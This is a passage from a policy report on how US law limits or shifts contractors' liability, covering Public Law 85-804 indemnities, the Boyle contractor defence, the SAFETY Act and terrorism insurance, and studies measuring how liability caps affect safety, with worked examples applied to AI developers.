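| Who grants it | The head of the agency, in the contract | The secretary of the military department, in the contract | A court, after the accident |
| Risks | Those the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear | Those the contract defines as unusually hazardous | Flaws in a design the government approved |
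| Can victims collect? | Yes | Yes | Not from the contractor |
| If the contractor was careless | Still protected | Still protected | Still protected, unless it hid a danger it knew about |

### What Public Law 85-804 covers

Public Law 85-804 lets the President authorise contracts without regard to other contracting laws when that would help national defence. An executive order passes this power to the Defense Department, NASA, the Department of Homeland Security, the General Services Administration (which buys for civilian agencies) and several others. Only the head of an agency can grant an indemnity, according to *Extraordinary Contractual Actions*, part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing. The agency doesn't need money in its budget to cover it. Indemnities are also exempt from the notice to Congress and 60-day wait required for other commitments above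 $150 million under the same law.

The standard clause is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* is an example from a real contract. The clause covers claims by outsiders and the contractor's employees for death, injury and property damage. It also covers damage to the contractor's or the government's property, but not lost profits. The government pays only for losses that insurance doesn't cover, and the contractor pays its deductible. The contractor can't shift more of the loss to the government by reducing its insurance later.

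Executive Order 10789, which LSU reproduces, allows the government to cover losses even if the contractor's own negligence caused them. The exception is wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's "principal officials" (people who run the business, a whole plant or a major separate operation), and even then the contractor loses only part of its protection.

Suppose an explosion at a rocket fuel plant causes $300 million of harm to neighbours and destroys the contractor's $80 million building and $50 million of government equipment. The contractor's insurance covers only the part of the neighbours' claims between $5 million and $100 million.

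| Cause of the explosion | Contractor pays | Insurer pays | Government pays or absorbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shift worker's carelessness | $5m | $95m | $330m |
| The plant manager's wilful misconduct | Up to $135m | $95m | $200m or more |

In the second case the contractor has to replace its own building, and the government can sue it for the equipment. The government still pays the neighbours $200 million. That protects the victims, but it means a contractor can pass most of the cost of harming outsiders on to the government, even when its managers caused the harm deliberately.

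### How a contractor applies

The steps are in *Special procedures for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks*, another part of the purchasing rules.

1. The contractor defines the dangerous risk and explains how the work exposes it to that risk. It also lists its insurance, with the limits, deductibles and exclusions.
2. The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, either refuses the request and gives reasons or recommends it. A recommendation has to include statements that the indemnity would help national defence, that the possible liability exceeds the insurance reasonably available, and that the contractor is complying with the government's safety requirements.
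3. The agency head decides, and can require the contractor to carry a certain amount of insurance.
4. The contract then includes the standard clause and the agreed definition of the risk. The contractor can extend the protection to its subcontractors if the government approves.

NASA's own version of the *Special procedures* requires contractors to apply six months in advance.

The safety check in step 2 happens before the agency grants the indemnity. The clause does not make later payments depend on continued compliance, although the agency head must find that each payment is "just and reasonable". OpenAI's copyright indemnity is stricter in this respect, because a customer that turns off the safety features loses its cover for outputs.

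The codified regulation also says that agencies may not use the law in a way that "encourages carelessness and laxity". The *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, omits that sentence. The council that writes the regulation called the change mainly a plain-language edit that removed more than 500 words, according to Schwabe's *FAR revisions for extraordinary contractual actions and the SAFETY Act*. George Mason University's *FAROut August 11, 2025* (2025) reported that the General Services Administration told its staff on 30 July 2025 to use the new text. The deletion probably matters little, because the old sentence gave officials no test to apply and the rewrite keeps the statement about safety compliance.

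### Research contracts

The research statute dates from 1956, and Congress later moved it from section 2354 to section 3861 of Title 10 of the US Code. It covers losses from injuries, deaths and property damage beyond what insurance pays, where the losses result from a risk that the contract defines as unusually hazardous.

The indemnity for research contracts is narrower than the one under Public Law 85-804. The loss has to arise directly from performing the contract, so an accident during a trial would qualify, but one years later with the finished product might not. The money must come from the contract's own funds, unspent research funds or a new appropriation. If an AI developer tested a model for the Army under such a contract, the indemnity could cover an accident in the test, but the developer would need a different indemnity once soldiers were using the model.

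### Agent Orange and the missing promise

Contractors without a written promise of indemnity usually can't recover their liability costs from the government. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996) concerned two chemical companies, Hercules and Thompson, that made the herbicide Agent Orange between 1964 and 1968 for use in the Vietnam War. The military ordered it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defence orders. The military also set the formula and told the companies to mark the drums with an orange band and no other description of the contents.

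In the late 1970s veterans began to sue nine manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange, saying that dioxin, a toxic by-product in it, had made them ill. The manufacturers settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before the trial. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of that and Thompson about $3.1 million, and the two companies together spent more than $9 million on their defence. Both then asked the government to reimburse them.

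The Supreme Court refused by six votes to two. The contracts contained no indemnity, and the Court would not infer one from the circumstances, for these reasons:

- By supplying a formula, the government implied that following it would produce the product. It did not imply that it would pay if the product later hurt someone.
- The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so an official was unlikely to have agreed to an unlimited indemnity.
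- Congress had passed detailed statutes for granting indemnities, including the two described above. Those statutes would be pointless if contractors could get the same protection without asking.
- The Defense Production Act protects a company from liability for obeying an order, but does not promise to repay the company if a court holds it liable anyway.

Justice Breyer's dissent focused on the companies' allegation that the government knew about the dangers and didn't tell them. If so, they couldn't have bought insurance against the risk or charged more for it. The majority replied that fairness didn't help the companies, since the injured veterans couldn't recover from the government either. An older rule bars service members from suing it over injuries connected with their service.

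The outcome gave the government little financial reason to be careful. It paid nothing towards the settlement, although the companies alleged that it had chosen the formula, controlled the labels and known the most about the danger. Bargaining over price can make a liability cap harmless, but not when the seller doesn't know how dangerous its product is. An indemnity would have moved the cost to the government, which could have changed the formula or the instructions to soldiers.

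### The government contractor defence

Hercules and Thompson might have won if they had gone to trial. Nearly 300 veterans opted out of the settlement, and the manufacturers defeated their claims by arguing that they had only made what the government ordered. The Supreme Court approved that argument four years after the settlement, in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988).

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed. It opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut, and other equipment blocked the handle. A jury awarded $725,000 against the manufacturer, but an appeals court overturned the award.

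By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The Court sent Boyle's case back because it was unclear whether the appeals court had applied the conditions properly.

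The majority reasoned that choosing a military design involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that Congress had protected the government from lawsuits over such choices. If contractors could be sued instead, they would raise their prices and the government would end up paying. The first two conditions limit the defence to features that an official considered. If the government orders a standard helicopter by its model number, it hasn't chosen the hatch's design, and the manufacturer remains liable.

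Justice Brennan argued in dissent that the approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who lacked the expertise to notice the defect. He also disputed the argument about prices, reasoning that liability might save the government money overall because it would encourage contractors to prevent deaths that are costly to the government too.

The government contractor defence can weaken the government's incentive to avoid bad designs, as well as the contractor's. Under an indemnity, the government pays the damages for a bad design. Under the defence, if a design that meets the three conditions kills a soldier, neither the contractor nor the government owes damages, though the government still loses a soldier and may pay survivors' benefits.

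### Why the defence rewards warnings but not testing

The Court added the third condition because a contractor might lose the contract by telling the government about a danger, and without the condition it could hide the danger without penalty. But the condition covers only dangers the contractor knows about, so a contractor that never looks for dangers can meet it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an approved design contains a serious flaw, which would cause $20 million of harm on average. A $2 million test would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost $1 million. The table shows the contractor's expected cost, assuming victims could always prove what the contractor knew.

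| What the contractor does | If it is liable for all harm | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $6m | $0 |
| Tests and fixes any flaw | $2.3m | $2.3m |
| Tests and warns, but the government keeps the design | $8m | $2m |
| Tests and hides any flaw | $8m | $8m |

Under the government contractor defence, a contractor that has already tested does much better by warning the government than by hiding the flaw. But its cheapest choice is to skip testing. A contractor liable for all harm would test and fix the flaw, which is also the best result for society.

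The Court considered a stricter rule adopted by another appeals court. Under that rule, a contractor that played more than a minimal part in the design could use the defence only if it had warned the government about the design's risks, told it about safer alternatives it reasonably knew of, and received clear authorisation to go ahead. The majority rejected this partly because it could discourage contractors from helping with designs. Brennan objected that the defence applies however obvious the flaw is, "so long as the contractor missed it".

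The government can remove much of the problem by ordering and paying for the test. Contractors also want a reputation for reliable equipment. No study appears to have measured whether the defence leads them to look for fewer dangers, so this part of the argument rests on theory.

### When the government pays, specifies and buys

An indemnity leaves the contractor with even less at stake. Suppose the government indemnifies the hypothetical developer, whose model might do $20 billion of harm, and the developer pays only a $5 million deductible. Its first $20 million of testing would then reduce its expected liability by $25,000. The threat of losing future sales could replace the missing incentive to test, but only if an accident would cost the developer billions of dollars in profit.

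The government's other powers matter more. Because it pays for accidents, it has a reason to write testing into the specifications, inspect the work and refuse a dangerous product. In contracts that reimburse the contractor's costs, it also pays for the testing, so the contractor has no reason to skimp on it. This arrangement works if officials know which precautions are worth buying, which they may not for a new technology. The officials who save money on testing also probably won't be the ones asking Congress for money after an accident.

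The threat to stop buying is also weak when there is only one supplier. Public Law 85-804 lets an agency raise the price it pays a contractor, with nothing in return, if losses would damage a company that national defence depends on, so such a supplier has less to fear from accidents and poor management.

### What the safety record shows

The case of BioPort, the only licensed US maker of anthrax vaccine, shows how these powers can combine. In 1998 the Army agreed under Public Law 85-804 to cover claims over adverse reactions and over failures of the vaccine to protect people. In 1999 the Defense Department raised the price it paid and advanced money to keep the company going. Meanwhile the Food and Drug Administration was finding manufacturing problems at the plant. The agency was the safeguard that worked, because it was not also the customer, and it didn't let BioPort release newly made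 vaccine until it had approved the renovated plant in January 2002. The problems had started before the indemnity, so the indemnity can't have caused them.

In a second case, the Army hired KBR in 2003 to restore Iraqi oil production, and agreed to indemnify it because the company couldn't buy enough insurance. National Guard soldiers later said that KBR had exposed them to a toxic chemical at a water treatment plant. An Oregon jury found KBR negligent in 2012 and awarded 12 soldiers about $85 million, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the Oregon court had no jurisdiction over the company. KBR also sued the government for refusing to indemnify it. A contractor that expects such a dispute has slightly more reason to be careful than the wording of the indemnity clause suggests.

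Neither case can show how careful the companies would have been without an indemnity, and lawsuits and public controversies reveal only some accidents. No public audit appears to compare the safety of indemnified contractors with that of others. An auditor could attempt the comparison, because agencies have to keep complete records of each request and decision. It would be difficult, because agencies grant indemnities for the most dangerous work, which would produce more accidents even if indemnities had no effect on care.

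### Commercial space launches

Since 1988 the government has also shared the risk of commercial rocket launches, including those for private customers. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest loss that a launch could plausibly cause to outsiders, ignoring outcomes less likely than about one in 10 million. The launch company must insure against that amount, up to $500 million. The government may pay claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, if Congress provides the money, and the company is liable for anything beyond that. This gives a company more reason to be careful than the defence clause does, because a more dangerous launch requires more insurance, up to the $500 million limit, and the government doesn't pay for harm caused by the company's wilful misconduct. The company also needs a licence, so the regulator can stop an unsafe launch. The government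 appears never to have paid a claim under the scheme, so the scheme's effect on safety is as hard to measure as that of the nuclear limit.

### Have AI suppliers received this protection?

There appears to be no public report of an AI developer asking for or receiving an indemnity under Public Law 85-804 or the research statute. This is weak evidence that no such indemnity exists, because agencies can keep these decisions secret for national security reasons and don't have to notify Congress in advance.

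An AI developer could make a plausible case for an indemnity. It would have to show that its possible liability exceeds the insurance it can reasonably buy, and Anthropic's warning to investors about insurance capacity would support that. The contract would also have to define the hazard, which is harder for a general-purpose model than for rocket fuel, because a definition such as "errors by the model" might cover almost anything. If the model could qualify as an anti-terrorism technology, the agency would need further approval, because the government prefers to use the SAFETY Act for such technologies.

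The contractor defence suits AI less well. Buying a standard model by name is like ordering the helicopter by its model number, since no official chose the features that might fail. The defence would be stronger if the government had told a developer to remove a particular safeguard and the removal caused the harm, though the developer would still have to disclose the dangers it knew about. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Compulsory reports could give the Pentagon information that the contractor defence only encourages contractors to volunteer.

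Federal purchasing terms mostly leave costs with AI suppliers. A standard federal clause cancels any promise in a supplier's terms that would make an agency pay an unlimited indemnity in breach of the Anti-Deficiency Act. That helps explain why OpenAI's federal contract drops the indemnity the company requires from business customers. A developer that sells to an agency without a special indemnity is therefore less protected than one that sells to the operator of a chemical plant. An executive order of July 2025 also requires new contracts for language models to make the supplier pay for removing the model if the agency cancels over a breach the supplier didn't fix. This rule doesn't settle who pays injured outsiders.

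Control over how agencies use the models could matter more. In March 2026 the General Services Administration published draft terms that would require AI suppliers to license their models for any lawful government purpose. A supplier that accepted this term could no longer forbid risky uses, but outsiders could still sue it. Developers would then be in a similar position to the Agent Orange manufacturers, unless they obtained an express indemnity.

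Anthropic refused to permit every lawful use of its models, citing mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections.

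The dispute also raised the possibility that the government would use the Defense Production Act to compel supply, as Grantham-Philips (2026) explained in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. A developer forced to supply a model could argue that the act protects it from lawsuits over the result. In the Agent Orange case, however, the government argued that this protection covers only claims by customers whose orders the company had to delay, and the Supreme Court left the question open.

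## What does the SAFETY Act protect, and has it improved safety?

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits what victims of a terrorist attack can recover from companies that sell anti-terrorism products. It covers sales to the government and to customers such as airports and stadiums, which can't indemnify their suppliers under Public Law 85-804 because only certain federal agencies have that power. The government pays nothing under the Act, so victims bear any losses above the limit. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the scheme, which is meant to stop the threat of lawsuits from deterring companies that could sell life-saving technology, according to DHS's *The Office of SAFETY Act Implementation*.

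### How a seller gets protection

The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), and National Law Review's *SAFETY Act Part III* (2024) describes the procedure.

1. The seller can send DHS a short pre-application, and staff usually comment on it within 21 days.
2. The seller files a full application, with evidence that the product works and details of its liability insurance.
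3. DHS reviews the application. The criteria include how effective the product is, whether the seller's possible liability is extremely large or impossible to estimate, and whether the seller would probably hold the product back without protection.
4. DHS sends a decision letter that sets the insurance the seller must carry. It can't demand more than insurers reasonably offer, at prices that would not "unreasonably distort" the price of the product.
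5. The protection typically lasts five years, and the seller has to apply to renew it.

DHS's *FAQs* tell applicants to expect a decision within about 120 days, but the average in August 2024 was about 170. DHS's *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act* estimates that an application for the basic level of protection takes 80 hours of work, or $8,000 at the department's assumed wage. SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Trends* reports that the president of NextGen Security, a security contractor, said the higher level took the company two years.

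### Designation and certification

| | Designation | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| What DHS looks for | A useful and effective product that meets the criteria in step 3 | Also that the product will perform as intended, match the seller's specifications and be safe to use |
| Most the seller can owe | The insurance that DHS told it to carry | Normally nothing, because the seller can use the government contractor defence |
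| Effect of fraud in the application | The cap has no exception for fraud | Victims can defeat the defence by proving fraud or wilful misconduct |

At both levels, victims can't get punitive damages, and courts subtract anything they receive from other sources, such as their own insurance. According to *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026), victims can sue only the seller, so an airport that uses an approved scanner owes them nothing if the scanner fails. The seller and its customers must also waive their claims against each other. The cap also applies to indemnities, so it overrides a more generous promise in a supply contract.

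Certification extends the defence that the Supreme Court approved in the *Boyle* helicopter case. The manufacturer in *Boyle* had to prove that it met the Court's three conditions, but a certified seller needs only its certificate, even if it sold the product to a private stadium and no official chose the design. To defeat the defence, victims must show that the seller lied to DHS during the review. The department's guidance, quoted in Biagini (2015), *OSAI issues guidance on the government contractor defense for certified anti-terror technologies*, requires a "knowing and deliberate intent to deceive the government". Carelessness in the application isn't enough and, on the wording of the statute, neither is hiding a flaw that the seller discovers after approval.

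These protections apply only once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was an "act of terrorism". The attack must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States (or to a US airline or ship abroad), and involve a weapon or method meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The definition doesn't mention a political motive. If the Secretary makes no determination, victims can sue under ordinary law and the cap doesn't apply.

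### What DHS has approved

The scheme started slowly, but DHS had made 240 awards by the end of 2008, including 65 that year, according to FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009). DHS's public list, *Approved Technologies*, shows roughly 500 approvals since February 2017, or about 50 a year, including some that have expired. Ramish and colleagues write that DHS has protected "thousands" of products and services but give no source. That figure could include approvals that sellers kept off the list, or companies that joined through *block designations*, which let a whole category of firms apply on a short form.

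The SAFETY Act counts services as technology, so it covers guard companies, the security programme at Wrigley Field and FedEx's transport of the national medical stockpile, as well as equipment such as baggage scanners and vehicle barriers.

DHS has also approved several products that use AI. A "trial" designation is temporary, normally lasting up to 36 months, and protects a seller while it gathers more evidence that its product works.

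| Product | What it does | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroEyes | Recognises firearms in video | March 2022 (trial) |
| Qylur | Finds weapons and explosives in bags | August 2022 |
| Omnilert Gun Detect | Analyses video from customers' cameras | March 2025 |
| VOLT AI | Flags events in live video for a person to review | July 2025 (trial) |
| IntelliSee | Recognises firearms in video | November 2025 |
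| ROC Watch | Detects faces and firearms in video | July 2026 (trial) |

ZeroEyes later earned a full designation, according to Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*.

All of these products do a narrow job. A general-purpose model would probably not qualify, because the product's specific purpose must be to counter terrorism or limit the harm it causes. A version adapted to screen luggage might qualify.

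The quality of the review depends heavily on the evidence that sellers supply. DHS doesn't take samples of products and has adopted no standards for judging them. Some products can be judged by outside standards instead. For example, Delta Scientific's vehicle barriers had all undergone crash tests under published standards, according to DHS's approved list.

DHS can miss a product's flaws when it approves it, as happened with Evolv Express, a walk-through weapons scanner approved in March 2022. That October, the scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student at a school, according to the FTC, the federal agency that polices false advertising. When the school made the scanner more sensitive, the false alarm rate rose to 50%. In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv of falsely advertising that the scanner would detect all weapons, and the company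 agreed to settle. DHS approved the scanner again in September 2026.

This is only weak evidence against the review, because the FTC's case was about what Evolv told customers, and DHS may have approved the scanner based on more modest claims. But the fraud exception covers only what a seller tells DHS, so a seller could exaggerate to schools and keep its protection.

### The Las Vegas lawsuits

On 1 October 2017 a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on a music festival and killed dozens of people. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the festival ground. In July 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 victims who had tried or threatened to sue it, asking the courts to rule that it owed them nothing, according to MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018).

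MGM argued that the SAFETY Act covered the shooting as an act of "mass violence", and that it was immune as a customer of Contemporary Services Corporation, the festival's security company, which had SAFETY Act certification. But "mass violence" isn't a legal term, and DHS had not designated the shooting an act of terrorism, as ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting victims* pointed out. According to the law firm Venable (2018), DHS had not designated any mass shooting an act of terrorism by then. One of Venable's lawyers thought that MGM should have asked for the designation first, and doubted that judges could make it themselves.

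If MGM had won, it would have been protected from claims over its own hotel's security because a contractor at the concert held a SAFETY Act certificate, and the victims could have sued only the contractor. MGM instead agreed in 2019 to settle with the victims for up to $800 million, with most of the money coming from its insurers.

Brian Finch, a lawyer who thought MGM was stretching the law, called MGM's suits the first test of the Act in 15 years. No court appears to have applied the Act's cap before or since.

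### Does the review make up for the cap?

Suppose the invented developer adapts its model to find explosives in freight. The accident is now a missed bomb that does $20 billion of harm, for which the developer would be strictly liable without the Act. In this example, DHS is certain to declare the attack an act of terrorism, and it requires the developer to carry $1 billion of insurance. That figure is high, since specialist AI policies now pay at most $50 million. The premium equals the insurer's average claims.

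The developer can get designation only if it has done as much testing as DHS requires. The table compares a rich developer, which would spend $60 million on testing without the Act, with a poorer one, which would spend $20 million.

| Testing DHS requires | Testing plus premium | Developer with $131bn | Developer with $5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10m | Applies, spends $0 | Applies, spends $0 |
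| $20m | $25m | Applies, spends $20m | Applies, spends $20m |
| $60m | $62.5m | Applies, spends $60m | Doesn't apply, spends $20m |
| $120m | $122m | Doesn't apply, spends $60m | Doesn't apply, spends $20m |

None of these rules makes either developer test more than it would have without the Act. The scheme is voluntary, so a developer applies only if that is cheaper than facing its ordinary liability, which is $110 million for the rich developer (including testing) and $45 million for the poorer one. A lax review is worse, because it lets the developer get the cap with less testing than it would otherwise have done.

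A well-chosen requirement can still raise quality. If DHS could require $40 million of testing, the poorer developer would agree, because its total cost would be below $45 million. DHS would have to know roughly what the protection was worth to each applicant, and require testing that cost a little less.

Once the developer has SAFETY Act approval, it has little reason to do more to improve safety. Raising its testing budget from $20 million to $60 million would cut its premium by only $2.5 million. Certification removes even that saving, because the insurer would expect to pay almost nothing in claims. The next renewal gives the developer some reason to keep the product working, but renewal may be years away.

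This result is somewhat weaker because a seller can't be sure that the Secretary will declare an attack an act of terrorism, and without a declaration its liability is unlimited. But for the rich developer, the chance of no declaration would have to exceed 79% before $60 million of testing was worthwhile. A chance that high seems unlikely for an attack that does $20 billion of harm, although it might be realistic for a shooting.

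The other is that security products mostly deal with ordinary crime, which the Act doesn't cover. A school could still sue over a scanner that missed a knife, and work that helps a scanner find knives may also help it find a terrorist's gun. The cap probably reduces care more in products that matter only in a mass attack, such as the anthrax detectors DHS has approved for postal mailrooms.

Customers may also become less careful, because a stadium that can't be sued over its scanners has less reason to staff them properly. Many venues apply for their own approval to cover gaps in their liability protection, and DHS then reviews their whole security operation.

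### More products or better ones?

The strongest argument for the Act is that it brings more security products into use, even if it doesn't improve each one. Suppose the freight model would earn the rich developer $80 million before testing and liability. The developer would not sell the model if those costs came to $110 million, but would if they came to $62.5 million. A detector that misses one bomb in ten is better than no detector, because the bombs would exist anyway. The argument is much weaker for the AI liability schemes modelled on the Act, because an AI model that causes an accident adds a danger that wasn't there before.

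There is little evidence on whether the Act has had either effect. DHS's *SAFETY Act Metrics* cover the number of applications and review times, not whether approved products fail less often. SecurityInfoWatch reports that certification has reduced sellers' insurance premiums, but this doesn't show that the products are safer, because insurers would charge less anyway when the Act limits what they might have to pay. A better test would compare the failure rates of approved products with those of similar products whose sellers never applied.

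### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Congress passed a second terrorism law in November 2002 to help insurers, which had almost stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act makes the federal government their reinsurer. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack and total losses pass $200 million, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the covered types of policy. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $1.2 billion of claims would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million.

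Insurers pay nothing in advance for this cover, which could create moral hazard. Above its deductible, an insurer keeps only 20 cents of each dollar that a safer building saves in claims, so it has less reason to offer the building's owner a discount. We can't tell from the programme's record whether this happens, because no certified attack has ever triggered it (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate did the same in September, but their bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The House scheduled another vote for the week of 7 December 2026, according to Newsroom America.

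## Where has the effect of limiting liability been measured?

Researchers have measured the effect of liability rules best in three US industries where the law changed for some people and not for others: small aircraft, medicine and Texas oil. Limits on liability didn't always reduce safety. Accidents in old aircraft fell after manufacturers stopped being liable for them, because pilots became more careful. Texas drillers did less damage after the state made them guarantee part of their clean-up costs. The studies of medicine disagree. This is better evidence than the nuclear record, where changes to the liability limit applied to every large reactor at once. But none of it concerns an AI company, and almost all of it concerns ordinary accidents.

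Several of the studies use a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose accidents fall by 20% among aircraft that a new law covers, and by 9% in the same years among aircraft that it doesn't cover. Better training or weather forecasts could explain the 9%, since they would help everyone, so the researcher credits the law with the other 11 percentage points. This method gives the wrong answer if something else changed for only one of the groups at the same time.

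### Aircraft older than 18 years

Before 1994, people could sue a US manufacturer over any plane it had ever built, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Cessna and Beech stopped making small aircraft, and Piper went bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 then barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. People who were not on board when a plane crashed could still sue.

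Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the law to study pilots and owners. Manufacturers had designed these planes decades earlier, so the law couldn't make them less safe. But owners could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, which gave them a new reason to avoid accidents.

An earlier version of the paper, Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), matched a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the federal register to accident reports from 1982 to 2003. It compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the law, and controlled for each plane's age and model. The law cut a plane's yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from a baseline of 0.74%. The final estimate was 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

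The result held in most checks. Planes that turned 18 in the years after 1994 also had about 11.5% fewer accidents once their manufacturers' liability ended. There was no fall in accidents when the analysis was rerun as if the law had passed in 1987. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old planes with 19-year-old ones showed a fall of about 15%, but this could have been due to chance.

Pilots seem to have changed how they flew. Night flying in the affected planes fell by about two thirds, and owners retired some of their old aircraft. Investigators record other precautions only after an accident, and careless pilots are likely to be overrepresented in accidents. The paper therefore examines accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, which should affect careful and careless pilots alike. After the law, pilots of the older planes in these accidents were more likely to have worn seat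 belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

The study's main weakness is that it doesn't measure how the law affected manufacturers' care, because it deliberately looked at planes the manufacturers could no longer redesign. It is also unclear which accidents became rarer. In the 2008 version, the whole fall came from minor accidents, which were only 12% of the total. Nearly all of them would have had to disappear, and the 2008 version itself treats that estimate as too large. Tabarrok later wrote in a post that major accidents not involving mechanical failure also fell. The type of accident matters for catastrophic risks because, as the 2008 version points out, pilots already had strong reasons to avoid serious crashes.

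Pilots' associations lobbied for the law, although it took away their members' right to sue, because they worried that manufacturers were leaving the industry. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found evidence that heavy liability had made flying more dangerous. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, sales of new planes fell by 90%, and pilots kept flying old ones. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. That estimate is evidence against liability only if lawsuits caused most of the fall in sales, and other things may have contributed.

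### Damage caps in medicine

Many US states cap *noneconomic damages*, which compensate malpractice victims for pain and suffering rather than medical bills or lost wages. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2008) studied how these caps and other changes in state law affected births between 1989 and 2001. Doctors performed more Caesarean sections after states adopted caps. Complications of labour and delivery also rose in some versions of the analysis, according to Healthcare Economist's *Tort Reform and Birth Outcomes* (2008). Unnecessary Caesareans put mothers at extra risk, so doctors who worry less about lawsuits may perform more of them.

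Another reform had the opposite effect from caps. Under the "deep pockets" rule, a victim could collect the whole award from any one defendant, such as a hospital, even if the doctor was mostly to blame. When states cut back this rule, Caesareans and complications fell. Both findings make sense if doctors respond to what they personally expect to pay. A cap reduces that amount, but cutting back the deep pockets rule may increase it, because the doctor can no longer rely on the hospital to cover the award.

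The effects were weaker for high-risk births, where the authors assumed that doctors have less choice about treatment. This supports attributing the effects to the law, which should matter most when doctors can choose. The main weakness is that most states with caps adopted them in the mid-1980s, before the birth records begin, so the study relies on a smaller number of later changes.

Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no link between bad birth outcomes and either these reforms or malpractice insurance prices. They suggest that fear of lawsuits may lead obstetricians to take more precautions than are worthwhile, and that limiting liability is unlikely to harm patients.

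Hospital injuries give stronger evidence that caps reduce safety. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped noneconomic damages. They compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with control states, according to an abstract posted by the consumer group Public Citizen. They measured safety with a US government agency's standard indicators, which count events such as a surgeon leaving an object inside a patient.

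According to a later summary of Zabinski and Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, the finding applies to certain non-fatal injuries, so it doesn't show that caps cause deaths. Five states is also a small group, and if their hospitals changed in some other way during those years, for example in how they recorded injuries, that change could look like an effect of the caps. Earlier studies of malpractice liability had found "weak, often null results", according to Black and Zabinski's 2015 draft of the same paper.

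### Military patients who can't sue

A cap leaves doctors with some liability. The US military's health system shows what happens when they have none, because active-duty patients can't sue over treatment by military doctors on a base. Retirees and family members can sue, and so can active-duty patients treated at a civilian hospital.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how much treatment doctors provide because they fear lawsuits. Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways, so simply comparing patients on and off base would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber therefore measured the gap between on-base and off-base treatment for active-duty patients, and subtracted the corresponding gap for patients who could sue in either place.

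Frakes and Gruber also studied places where the military closed a hospital, which pushed some active-duty patients into civilian care. Their *Online Appendix* lists 15 such hospitals. After a closure, the amount of treatment active-duty patients received rose by about 3% to 4% compared with other military patients nearby. Leaving out any one of the hospitals didn't change the paper's results.

*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018) reports that immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital patients by about 5%, and that diagnostic testing was 22% lower among patients who couldn't sue. It found no measurable harm in deaths, readmissions or other outcomes, so doctors may have been skipping tests that patients didn't need. The equivalent for an AI developer would be dropping its least useful safety tests first.

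The setting is unusual, however, because military doctors are more likely to earn a salary, so they may have less to gain from ordering tests, and active-duty patients are healthier than most people. The same doctors also treat these patients' family members who can sue. If the doctors keep the same habits with everyone, the study understates the effect of complete immunity.

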